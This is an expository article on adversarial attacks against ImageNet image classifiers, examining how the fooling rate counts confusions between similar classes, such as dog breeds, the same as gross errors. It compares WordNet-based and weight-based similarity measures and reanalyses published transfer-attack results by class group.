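# Adversarial attacks on ImageNet and confusion among similar classes

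## Attacks, fooling rates and the uneven classes of ImageNet

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture, choosing from a fixed list. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the picture, usually one a person would not notice, that makes the classifier return a different name. Much of the research on such attacks uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. The usual scoring counts turning one breed into another the same as turning a dog into a ship, so two attacks with a 90% success rate can do very different amounts of damage.

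### From an image to a label

To a classifier, a colour photograph is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each runs from 0 to 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic and ends with 1,000 raw scores, one per class, called logits. Logits can be negative and have no natural unit, so a last step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities:

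$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$. The probabilities add up to 1 and keep the order of the logits. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of a Siberian husky and assigns a logit of 9.0 to "Siberian husky", 8.5 to "Eskimo dog" and −2 to "container ship", with the other classes too low to matter. These figures are invented. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 62% for the husky, 38% for the Eskimo dog and 0.001% for the ship. The classifier labels the picture correctly, but only narrowly ahead of another sled dog.

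Researchers often look at the five highest classes as well as the first, a habit that comes from the annual ImageNet competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that each photograph has only one official label but may show several things. A picture labelled "strawberry", for example, may also contain an apple. The organisers therefore accepted an answer if the official label was anywhere among five guesses (top-5), and for some years also scored the first guess alone (top-1). If the husky and the Eskimo dog swap places, the top-1 answer becomes wrong but the top-5 answer stays right.

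### What an attack changes

Write $x$ for the original image and $\delta$ for the change, or perturbation. If the classifier labels $x$ correctly and $x + \delta$ wrongly, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example. Without some limit on $\delta$ this would be trivial, since the attacker could simply paste in another photograph. The commonest limit is the L-infinity bound,

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

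under which no single number in the image may change by more than $\epsilon$, although all 150,528 may change at once.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, kept $\epsilon$ to at most 16 in most of their experiments, because people see a perturbation of that size as slight noise, if they see it at all. With $\epsilon = 16$, a red value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136, and a value of 250 anything from 234 to 255, the top of the scale. They also tried values up to 128, at which their simplest attack left pictures that even humans could not recognise, so a wrong label on such a picture is little evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

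Many papers write the bound as a fraction of 255. In an example from Guo, Qian and colleagues' survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), the classifier VGG-19 recognises a robin with 98.23% confidence but misclassifies it after changes of at most 4/255. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues allowed changes of up to 38/255, about 15% of the full range, because they needed many examples that also fooled other classifiers. Some attacks have no fixed $\epsilon$ and search for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Different papers therefore often report success rates for attacks of quite different strength.

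Kurakin and colleagues point out that random noise causes far fewer errors than an adversarial perturbation, even when the noise is much larger. The attacker has to know which way to change each number in the image. This is easiest with white-box access, which means full knowledge of the network's architecture and weights. The attacker can then calculate whether raising each number would raise or lower the classifier's loss. The loss here is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct class, so it grows as the classifier becomes less sure of the right answer.

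Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any label other than the original one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the one label that the attacker chose in advance. For the husky, an untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 other labels, such as "Eskimo dog" or "container ship", whereas an attack that targets "container ship" succeeds only with that label.

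An attacker without white-box access can build the adversarial example on a different classifier, and it often works on the real one too. This is known as transfer. Ozbulak and colleagues define two grades of it for examples built with a target class in mind. Suppose the attacker perturbs the husky until classifier A labels it "container ship", then gives the same image to classifier B. The transfer is targeted if B also predicts "container ship" and untargeted if B predicts "Eskimo dog", which still counts as a success under untargeted scoring.

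Targeted attacks on ImageNet transfer between classifiers far less often than untargeted ones. According to Ozbulak and colleagues, this is why many papers that propose a new attack or compare attacks across classifiers report only untargeted transfer and do not examine which wrong labels the classifiers predict. Those labels would be particularly useful to know when studying transfer.

### The fooling rate

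The standard score for an untargeted attack is the fooling rate, the share of attacked images whose predicted label changes. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i + \delta_i)\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $\hat{y}(x_i)$ is the label before the attack and $\hat{y}(x_i+\delta_i)$ is the label after it. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Careful evaluations use only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, so the original label is also the true label, called the source class. Mopuri and colleagues used 10,000 such images. Ozbulak and colleagues required all seven of their classifiers to be right, which left 19,025 of the 50,000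 images in ImageNet's validation set.

The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes after an attack, regardless of what the new label is. If an attack changes the labels of 90 out of 100 husky photographs, the fooling rate is 90% whether all 90 are now labeled Eskimo dogs or container ships.

Mopuri and colleagues show this with a real image of a mixing bowl, which they used to test seven attacks on the classifier GoogLeNet. All seven changed the label, so they have the same fooling rate on this image. Some of the new labels were things of roughly the same shape, such as "eggnog" (often photographed in a bowl) and "thimble". Others, such as "wool" and "viaduct", look nothing like a bowl.

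The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues still uses this measure, which it calls the attack success rate. The rate is the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples, and an untargeted attack counts as successful "regardless of which incorrect class is chosen". The definition is consistent, but how much it hides depends on the list of classes. If no classes looked alike, every change of label would be a substantial mistake.

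### A thousand classes, 118 of them dogs

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English that groups nouns into sets of synonyms (synsets) and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "husky" sits below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". By August 2014 the full ImageNet had pictures for 21,841 synsets. The 1,000 classes that nearly everyone uses were selected for the competition, as Russakovsky and colleagues describe. In 2010 the organisers drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, partly to remove things that are hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with breeds of dog to test whether classifiers could make fine distinctions. The list has stayed the same since.

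ImageNet includes similar classes on purpose. They made the competition harder for classifiers, and they also make untargeted attacks easier, although nobody was designing a test for attacks at the time. The only structural rule was that no class could be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. This rules out a general "dog" class alongside "Siberian husky" but allows any number of sibling classes.

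In the early years, the organisers also computed a hierarchical error, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. They dropped it from 2012 on because it ranked the classifiers in the same order as the simpler scores did. That was a sensible reason for a contest between classifiers on ordinary photographs, but the hierarchical error might still rank attacks differently from the simpler scores.

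The resulting list covers the world very unevenly. Ozbulak and colleagues counted the classes under each branch of WordNet, and some of their groups are shown below. The groups are nested, so the canines are also counted among the organisms.

| WordNet group | Classes |
|---|---|
| Artifact | 522 |
| Organism | 410 |
| Canine | 130 |
| Bird | 59 |
| Clothing | 49 |
| Insect | 27 |
| Motor vehicle | 22 |
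| Feline | 13 |
| Aircraft | 4 |

ImageNet has three classes for people, "groom", "ballplayer" and "scuba diver", and well over a hundred for the domestic dog, a single species. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also draws this contrast. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had ecologists go through the wild animals and found 93 classes for mammals, which have about six thousand species, and 27 for insects, which have about a million known species. Of some sixty eagle species, only the bald eagle has a class.

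Some classes overlap despite the rule. The ecologists put 11.9% of the 269 wild-animal classes, about 32, in this category. For example, "tusker" (an elephant with long tusks) and "African elephant" are separate classes, although most tuskers are African elephants. If an attack changes the predicted label from one to the other, the new label may well be correct.

The number of dog classes varies from paper to paper. Mopuri and colleagues count 117 breeds, about 12% of all classes, while Russakovsky and colleagues count 120. The table above has 130 canines. ImageNet's class numbers, which run from 0 to 999 and keep related animals together, explain most of the difference. *L-WISE* (2024), a study of how people learn visual categories, assigns numbers 151 to 268 to dogs, which makes 118 classes, and starts the house cats at 281. The wild canids start with the timber wolf at 269, as the class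 table in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) confirms. That leaves twelve classes for wolves, foxes and the like (WordNet's canines include the hyena, which zoologists place nearer to cats), and 118 plus 12 is 130. The 118 dogs and five house cats add up to 123, which matches Ozbulak and colleagues' figure for domesticated animals.

The best figures are 118 dog classes and 130 canine classes. Using 117, 118 or 120 dog classes barely changes a paper's results. Choosing canines instead of dogs can change them, because a husky misclassified as a timber wolf is still in the canine group but no longer in the dog group.

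### The sled-dog remark

None of this came up on the two datasets that dominated early work on attacks, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has ten classes, one for each handwritten digit. CIFAR-10 also has ten: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Cats and dogs are fairly close, as are automobiles and trucks, but all dogs share one class, so an attack that changes a dog's label has at least made the classifier take it for something other than a dog.

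In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues described two attacks that lower the probability of the correct class without specifying which wrong class should replace it. They considered this good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and "highly distinct from each other". But on ImageNet, they warned, such attacks can lead to "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore added a targeted attack that aims for the class the classifier considers least likely.

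They did not measure how common the uninteresting cases were. Their comparison of attacks gives top-1 and top-5 accuracy on all 50,000 validation images. Even at the smallest $\epsilon$ tested, 2, the simplest attack cut top-1 accuracy by half and top-5 accuracy by about 40%. The fall in top-5 accuracy means that the right answer often dropped out of the first five places and did not merely swap with the runner-up. But ImageNet has 118 dog classes, so a husky can fall to tenth place behind nine other breeds.

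"Uninteresting" may also not be the right word. If a change that nobody can see switches the classifier's label from husky to Eskimo dog, the attacker has still altered its answer. Mopuri and colleagues, who want better measures than the fooling rate, grant that every change of label should count the same for robustness, but object that some mistakes are much more serious in practice. It is therefore an open question how much of the fooling on ImageNet consists of confusions between similar classes, and whether an attack should get credit for them.

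## Deciding which classes count as similar

Counting confusions between similar classes requires first deciding which classes are similar. A Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog clearly are, but it is less obvious whether a husky is similar to a timber wolf or a cat, or a mixing bowl to a glass of eggnog. Ozbulak and colleagues end their study with the open question of how to measure similarity between classes. Most work relies on WordNet, which reflects what the class names mean, or on the classifier's own weights, which reflect what it learned from the photographs.

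### Membership of a group

The simplest measure is a yes or no. Pick an entry in WordNet, such as "canine", and treat all ImageNet classes below it as one group $G$:

$$\text{same}_G(i,j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \in G \text{ and } j \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If an attack changes a husky's label to "timber wolf", the value is 0 when $G$ is "dog" and 1 when $G$ is "canine". The label "tabby cat" is outside both groups but within the mammals, which have 218 classes by Ozbulak and colleagues' count, and "robin" is within the vertebrates, which have 337. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that larger groups naturally include more confusions. For example, 409 wrong labels would still keep a husky among the organisms.

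Group membership needs no threshold and anyone can check it by hand, but it is crude. All dogs count as equally similar, so a golden retriever is as close to a Chihuahua as to a Labrador, while a sled dog and a wolf that look much alike can be in different groups.

### Wu-Palmer similarity

A graded measure avoids the hard edge. Wu and Palmer proposed one in 1994 for comparing words, and *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011) gives it in this form:

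$$\text{Wup}(i,j) = \frac{2\,d(a)}{d(i) + d(j)}$$

Here $a$ is the lowest common ancestor, the most specific WordNet entry above both classes, and $d$ is depth, counted from the top of the hierarchy.

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, print the full WordNet path for a few classes, which makes it possible to do the sum by hand. The top entry, "entity", has depth 1. "Dog" is at 14, "retriever" at 17 and "golden retriever" at 18. Another breed of retriever at depth 18 therefore has a similarity to the golden retriever of

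$$\frac{2 \times 17}{18 + 18} = 0.94.$$

For a breed at the same depth that shares only "dog" with the golden retriever, it is 28/36, or 0.78. "Garbage truck" is at depth 12, and its path parts from the dog's just after "whole", at depth 4, where one continues to "living thing" and the other to "artifact". The similarity of a golden retriever and a garbage truck is

$$\frac{2 \times 4}{18 + 12} = 0.27.$$

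Not everyone counts depth the same way. *Description and Evaluation of Semantic Similarity Measures Approaches* (2013) uses the number of links from the top, so "entity" has depth 0. The dog and the truck then score 6/28, or 0.21, and the two distant breeds score 26/34, or 0.76. The differences are small but can move a pair above or below a threshold.

Wu-Palmer similarity is a reasonably good measure of meaning. *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* lists a correlation of 0.80 between it and people's ratings of word pairs. But WordNet's hierarchy produces some odd scores. It places garbage trucks under "container", at depth 7, so a garbage truck's similarity to a container at depth 9, such as a bucket, is 14/21, or 0.67. A golden retriever has the same similarity to an equally deep carnivore that is not a canine.

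### Tree distance

Researchers who study how bad a classifier's mistakes are tend to use a distance instead. Liang and Davis (2025), in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, define it as the height of the lowest common ancestor:

$$D(i,j) = \text{height}(a)$$

The height of an entry is the number of steps from it down to the deepest class below it. In one part of their tree, "knife" includes "cleaver" and "letter opener", "edge tool" includes "knife" and "hatchet", and "tool" includes "edge tool" and "power tool". Considering only that part, a cleaver is at distance 1 from a letter opener, 2 from a hatchet and 3 from a power drill.

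Their full ImageNet tree has a height of 13 and covers 998 classes. They dropped two classes with confusing labels and removed some very abstract entries by hand, including "object" and "whole". Each entry in their tree can have only one parent, but WordNet lists dogs under both "canine" and "domesticated animal", so anyone building such a tree has to choose one. Distances from two papers are comparable only if both used the same tree.

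Tree distance can also disagree with Wu-Palmer similarity, although both use WordNet. The golden retriever is four steps below "dog", so in the untrimmed hierarchy any two breeds that share only "dog" are at a distance of at least 4, further apart than the cleaver and the power drill. Wu-Palmer similarity is high for the same two breeds, at about 0.78, because "dog" is deep in the hierarchy. WordNet's very fine division of dogs therefore increases both the tree distance between breeds and their Wu-Palmer similarity.

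### Similarity between weight vectors

WordNet contains no information about what things look like. Mopuri and colleagues wanted to measure visual similarity, but no comparable hierarchy exists for appearance, and they thought having people rate so many pairs of classes would be too difficult. They therefore took the similarities from the classifier.

The last layer of a classifier receives a list of numbers, $h$, that summarises the picture. It calculates the logit of class $j$ as $z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$, where the weight vector $w_j$ and the constant $b_j$ are fixed after training. The more closely $h$ points in the direction of $w_j$, the higher the logit, so $w_j$ works as a template for the class. Mopuri and colleagues measure how alike two templates are by the cosine of the angle between them:

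$$\text{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

The result runs from −1 to 1. If each class had only two weights, the husky might have (3, 4), the Eskimo dog (4, 3) and the container ship (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, so the husky and the Eskimo dog would score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the husky and the ship would score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Real values are much lower. In GoogLeNet, the lowest is about −0.25, and 95% of pairs are below 0.1.

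This similarity matters to an attacker because the gap between two logits is $(w_i - w_j) \cdot h$ plus a constant. If the two weight vectors are nearly equal, the gap hardly depends on the picture, and if the gap is also small, a slight change in $h$ can reverse it.

### Setting a threshold

A graded measure needs a cut-off before it can produce a count. Mopuri and colleagues used 0.7 for Wu-Palmer similarity and 0.1 for weight similarity, and counted pairs below the threshold as dissimilar. Each threshold lies near the 95th percentile of all class pairs, where the curve of sorted similarities bends sharply upwards. The Wu-Palmer threshold is higher because Wu-Palmer scores are generally high, with half of all pairs above 0.4.

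A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, so the top 5% is about 25,000 pairs, or an average of about 50 similar classes per class, though the number varies widely between classes. The 118 dog classes form 6,903 pairs, and even breeds whose closest shared category is "dog" score about 0.78, so dog pairs make up more than a quarter of the pairs above the Wu-Palmer threshold. If ImageNet had more dogs, the 95th percentile would be higher. A percentile is a convenient way to choose a threshold, but it depends on which classes are in the list, and it isn't evidence that people would see a pair scoring 0.69 as different and a pair scoring 0.71 as alike.

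To illustrate the effect of moving the threshold, the table gives the Wu-Palmer similarity between a golden retriever and another class at the same depth, 18, for different choices of the lowest ancestor they share.

| Lowest common ancestor | Depth | Wu-Palmer similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 17 | 0.94 |
| Hunting dog | 15 | 0.83 |
| Dog | 14 | 0.78 |
| Canine | 13 | 0.72 |
| Carnivore | 12 | 0.67 |
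| Mammal | 10 | 0.56 |
| Animal | 7 | 0.39 |

A threshold of 0.7 separates canines from other carnivores. At 0.5, every mammal in the table counts as similar to a golden retriever. At 0.8, a breed that shares only the category "dog" with the golden retriever counts as dissimilar, so an attack that reaches it gets full credit. The result also depends on the depth of the other class. With the threshold at 0.7, a cat at depth 16 would score 24/34, or 0.71, and count as similar, but a cat at depth 18 would score 0.67 and count as dissimilar.

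Mopuri and colleagues tried several thresholds on the classifier VGG-19. As the threshold fell, fewer of the new labels counted as dissimilar and the seven attacks became hard to tell apart. Higher thresholds usefully brought out finer differences between the attacks, but at 0.8 or above some of those differences may concern which kind of dog the new label names. Very low thresholds are also a problem, because it makes little sense to rank pairs of classes whose closest common ancestor is "whole" or "object". Filus and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the depth of the common ancestor has no bearing on similarity until it exceeds about 5.

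Counting serious mistakes by tree distance also requires a cut-off. Liang and Davis treat ImageNet mistakes at a distance of 7 or more as highly severe.

### When meaning and appearance disagree

Brain coral is an animal with a grooved, rounded surface, and jackfruit is a large fruit with a knobbly one. Their Wu-Palmer similarity is 0.46, only slightly higher than that of a typical pair of ImageNet classes and well below 0.7. Their weight similarity in GoogLeNet is 0.23, more than twice the threshold. Mopuri and colleagues found the pair while testing DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The label it produced already ranked second before the attack. Confusing the two classes is a serious error when judged by meaning, even though the classifier represents them as similar.

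Other pairs are close because of their surroundings. "Yurt" (a round tent) and "alp" have a weight similarity of 0.137. Photographs of both tend to include sky and open landscape, and a yurt's outline is a little like a mountain's. "Eggnog" and "mixing bowl" have a similarity of 0.25 because of the bowls in the eggnog pictures. The classifier learns only from labelled pictures, so whatever regularly appears alongside an object can become part of the template for that object.

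Filus and colleagues found the same in newer networks, which they trained on 100 ImageNet classes. EfficientNetV2 had similar weights for "coral reef" and "rock beauty", a reef fish. To find out why, they looked for the training pictures of each class that fitted the other class's template worst, which were a reef seen from a distance and a fish out of water. The same network put "coral reef" close to "bolete", a mushroom that grows in clusters, probably because of its shape. Mopuri and colleagues call the measure "visual similarity", which is slightly misleading because the measure mixes the look of the object with the look of its usual setting.

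### Is weight similarity circular?

Taking the similarities from the model under attack risks circular reasoning. Classes with similar weights are classes that the model can easily confuse, so finding that an attack moves most images to such classes comes close to finding that the model confuses classes it already tends to confuse. Filus and colleagues compared weight similarities with the confusions that eight networks made on ordinary test images. The two agreed better in the networks whose similarities matched WordNet at a deeper level. This adds to the worry, because a measure that predicts a model's errors well does not provide an independent way to assess them.

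Mopuri and colleagues reply that the similarities are not specific to one model. They calculated them for four networks with different designs (CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and found that the variance between networks averaged only 0.0006, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.025.

The reply helps less than it seems to, because nineteen in twenty pairs have a similarity below 0.1, so the average consists almost entirely of pairs that are dissimilar in every network. Similarities could vary little between networks for those pairs, yet the top 5% could still contain different pairs in each network. A standard deviation of 0.025 is also not negligible next to a threshold of 0.1, particularly for a pair such as yurt and alp, at 0.137.

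The four networks learned the same task from the same photographs. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared many ImageNet models with human similarity judgements and found that differences between the models came mainly from the training objective and other training settings, and much less from the architecture. We should therefore expect networks that differ mostly in architecture to agree. Their agreement is good evidence that the similarities are not a quirk of GoogLeNet, but weak evidence that they hold beyond ImageNet classifiers.

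The model's own class similarities are the right ones to use when testing whether an attack merely pushes an image into a class that the model already represented as nearby, but they are a poor basis for claiming that the resulting error is harmless.

### Human judgements and newer vision models

One solution is to take the similarities from a different kind of network. Filus and colleagues also tested CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. Neither has a final layer with one weight vector per class, so the researchers compared the features the networks extract from each class's pictures. They also checked how deep in WordNet the most similar classes met. The average depth was between 7.5 and 7.9 for these two models, slightly deeper than for most ordinary classifiers. It was between 8.4 and 9.1 when the similarities came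 from WordNet itself. An assessor can therefore get a plausible measure from a model trained without the ImageNet labels, although the model may still confuse an object with its background.

People can judge similarity directly. In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) collected such judgments for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In each of 384,277 trials, a participant saw one picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Roads and Love used these choices to estimate a position for every image in an abstract space, and defined the similarity of two images as $e^{-10r}$, where $r$ is the distance between them. At a distance of 0.05 the similarity is 0.61, and at 0.3 it is 0.05.

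Because the positions belong to images rather than classes, an assessor could use them to check whether a particular mixing bowl looks like the pictures labelled "eggnog". However, Roads and Love had not yet collected enough judgements for the positions of the full set to become stable. They also stress that similarity depends on context. For example, a beer bottle is similar to cigarettes if one is thinking of age limits, but to soda if one is thinking of drinks.

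A common way to average out the context is the odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that does not belong. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025) defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people choose neither as the odd one out, averaged over many third images. If people chose the third image in 95 of 100 trials with a husky and an Eskimo dog, the two images would have a similarity of 0.95.

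Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used this task to find out where vision models and people disagree. When two of the three pictures came from one category and the third from another, ordinary classifiers and models trained on captions mostly did well, matching the majority choice in about 82% to 94% of cases. When all three came from broadly different categories, the original models matched it in only 36% to 57% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. One of these models, a standard image classifier, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. After further training on judgements that imitate human ones, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

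*A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (2026) supports the same conclusion. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the rank correlation with human similarity judgements on one set of images was 0.32 within categories and 0.02 between categories.

Basing the similarity measure on human judgements would probably change little for confusions between dog breeds, since almost any measure groups most dogs together. It would change how errors that cross categories are classified. For example, a lizard labelled as a plant might count as a confusion between similar classes under a measure taken from an ordinary classifier, but not under one based on human judgements.

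Human judgments of similarity are also imperfect. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' data, an individual agreed with the majority 89% of the time about category boundaries but only 62% of the time about broadly different things. People are therefore fairly reliable at judging whether two classes belong together, but much less reliable at judging whether a dog is further from a ship than from a mushroom. This is a reason to use plain groups, even though they are crude.

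### Matching the measure to the question

Group membership is enough to measure how much of an attack's success comes from causing one dog breed to be classified as another. It also gives the result that is easiest for others to reproduce, provided the assessor lists the classes in the group and does not switch between "dog" and "canine".

Wu-Palmer similarity or tree distance is better for measuring how far the new labels are from the old ones in meaning. It is best to publish the whole distribution, or at least the counts at several thresholds, and to state how depth was counted or which tree was used. Weight similarity from the attacked model suits questions about how the attack works. It is unsuitable for ranking different models by how much the attack harms them, because the similarity measure would differ from model to model. One fixed outside model, preferably one trained in a different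 way, would work for that comparison.

Determining whether a person would find the mistake understandable requires human judgements, or a model trained to reproduce them. The assessor should always fix the measure and the threshold before looking at the attack's results. Raising the Wu-Palmer threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 reclassifies many changes from one breed to another as serious errors, even if the attack stays the same.

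## Measuring how much of the fooling stays among similar classes

Once the assessor has chosen a group of classes, counting the confusions within it requires only a list of the successful attacks, with the source class and post-attack label of each. Choosing the denominator is harder, because the same confusions between dogs can make up 85% of one total and 10% of another.

### Share, contribution and ratio to chance

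Suppose $S$ attacks succeed across the whole dataset. Of these, $n_G$ start from an image in the group $G$, and $m_G$ both start and end in $G$, which makes them within-group confusions. If the group has $g$ classes, then

$$\text{within-group share} = \frac{m_G}{n_G}$$

$$\text{contribution to total fooling} = \frac{m_G}{S}$$

$$\text{ratio to chance} = \frac{m_G/n_G}{(g-1)/999}$$

The denominator of the last fraction is the share of wrong labels we would expect to fall in the group if they were drawn at random. A successful attack rules out the source class, which leaves 999 labels, and $g-1$ of them are in the group. For the 130 canines, the expected share is 129/999, or 12.9%.

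In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 500 images. Sixty of them show canines, and the classifier labels 48 of those as another kind of canine. Six show aircraft, and it labels three of those as another kind of aircraft. The within-group share is 80% for canines and 50% for aircraft, and their contributions to the 500 successes are 9.6% and 0.6%. The ratio to chance is 6.2 for canines but more than 160 for aircraft, because ImageNet has only four aircraft classes and a random wrong label would almost never be one of the other three.

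The share describes what happens to a picture of a dog once an attack on it has worked, while the contribution measures how much dogs affect the attack's overall score. If the attack in the example had a fooling rate of 90% and the assessor stopped counting confusions between canines as successes, the rate would fall by 9.6% of its value, to about 81%. The ratio shows whether the wrong labels are more concentrated in the group than its size alone would explain.

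The share and the contribution are linked:

$$\frac{m_G}{S} = \frac{m_G}{n_G} \times \frac{n_G}{S}$$

A group's contribution is its share multiplied by the fraction of successful attacks that start in the group. Unlike shares, contributions can be added across groups that do not overlap.

### The dog-breed experiment

Mopuri and colleagues tested the sled-dog remark directly. They attacked GoogLeNet with each of their seven attacks, using 800 validation images from 117 dog breeds, about seven per breed. For each attack, they measured the percentage of dog images that GoogLeNet then assigned to a different breed. This percentage was high for the attacks that calculate a separate perturbation for each image. The attacks that add one fixed pattern to every image also made GoogLeNet mistake dogs for other breeds, even though such attacks tend to push images of all kinds towards a few labels.

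In their conclusion, they write that PGD (projected gradient descent), a strong attack that changes the image in many small steps, achieves over 85% fooling by confusing fine-grained classes that make up only about 12% of the total. The experiment used only pictures of dogs, so the 85% is a percentage of dog images, not the share of PGD's success on ImageNet that dogs account for.

The arithmetic also counts against the misreading. If 12% of the images in a dataset show dogs, confusions among dog classes can affect at most 12% of the images. If those confusions made up 85% of all the fooling, the attack would fool at most about 14% of the dataset, which would make it a weak attack.

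To get from the share to the contribution, we need to know how often the attack succeeds on dogs compared with everything else. The simplest assumption is that it fools all classes equally often. About 12% of the successful attacks then start from a dog, and 85% of those end at another dog:

$$0.85 \times 0.12 = 0.10$$

Confusions between dogs would therefore make up about 10% of PGD's fooling.

The 85% is a percentage of all the dog images attacked, including any whose label did not change. The within-group share counts only successful attacks, so it is at least 85%. For example, if PGD changed the label on 95% of the dog images and 85% became other dogs, the share would be 85/95, or 89%. With 117 breeds, the share expected by chance is 116/999, or 11.6%, so the actual share is at least 7.3 times that. With 800 images, the margin of error on the 85% is about 2.5 percentage points. That is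 precise enough for dogs as a whole, but seven images per breed are far too few to show which breeds are most easily confused.

### Attacks that transfer between seven networks

The study by Ozbulak and colleagues covers all 1,000 classes, so it measures the contribution directly, without assuming equal fooling. They used five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Large). They took the 19,025 images that all seven networks classify correctly, built adversarial examples from them on each network, and tested these on the other six. They built the examples with PGD and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small total change to the image.

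Adversarial images built on each of the seven networks were tested on the other six, so each original image could yield up to 42 successful transfers per attack. The researchers obtained 289,244 successful transfers, 173,549 with PGD and 115,695 with Carlini-Wagner. That total is about 18% of the 1.6 million possible.

Each attack aimed to make the network it was built on predict a particular wrong class. Ozbulak, Anzaku, De Neve and Van Messem picked that class at random, with up to five tries, as they explain in a companion paper, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021).

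Because the targets were chosen at random, a picture of a canine had another canine as its target 12.9% of the time. If the second network had simply repeated the attacker's target label, about 13% of the canines would have stayed canines, which is the chance level. In fact, 84.6% did. Examples aimed at another breed may transfer more easily, so canine targets may be somewhat more common among the successes than among the attempts, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

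Ozbulak and colleagues also checked whether the new label was already among the second network's five highest classes for the clean image. It was in the top five in 71.1% of cases and in the top three in 59.6%. Since the correct class ranks first, only four of the top five are wrong labels, and a wrong label chosen at random would be one of them 0.4% of the time.

The paper's text gives 215,717 as the count behind the 71.1%, but 215,717 out of 289,244 is 74.6%. The most likely explanation is one mistyped digit, since 205,717 would give 71.1%. The tables and the abstract both give 71%.

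The researchers took the top-5 result as a hint, but not proof, that many of the successful attacks caused plausible mistakes. They therefore used WordNet to count how many of the new labels fell in the same group as the source class.

### Results by group

The counts below are theirs, and the last two columns follow from those counts and the number of classes. The first eight groups do not overlap. Crustaceans are also counted as arthropods.

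| Group | Classes | Successful attacks from group | Ending in group | Within-group share | Contribution | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 53,294 | 45,089 | 84.6% | 15.6% | 6.6 |
| Bird | 59 | 22,402 | 15,993 | 71.4% | 5.5% | 12.3 |
| Arthropod | 47 | 13,200 | 8,863 | 67.1% | 3.1% | 14.6 |
| Primate | 20 | 9,333 | 5,301 | 56.8% | 1.8% | 29.9 |
| Reptile | 36 | 7,635 | 4,795 | 62.8% | 1.7% | 17.9 |
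| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 6,206 | 2,751 | 44.3% | 1.0% | 27.7 |
| Aquatic vertebrate | 16 | 5,355 | 2,383 | 44.5% | 0.8% | 29.6 |
| Feline | 13 | 3,895 | 1,998 | 51.3% | 0.7% | 42.7 |
| Crustacean | 9 | 2,035 | 955 | 46.9% | 0.3% | 58.6 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 9,288 | 5,445 | 58.6% | 1.9% | 13.9 |
| Clothing | 49 | 12,010 | 4,660 | 38.8% | 1.6% | 8.1 |
| Mechanism | 12 | 2,814 | 45 | 1.6% | 0.02% | 1.5 |

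Canines have by far the highest share and contribution but one of the lowest ratios. This is partly because a share cannot exceed 100%, which limits the ratio to $999/(g-1)$, or 7.7 for canines and about 125 for crustaceans. The ratio for canines, 6.6, is close to its limit. The ratio for crustaceans is about nine times as large but less than half its limit. It is larger because crustaceans are much less likely to be confused with each other by chance, not because they are more prone to confusion than canines.

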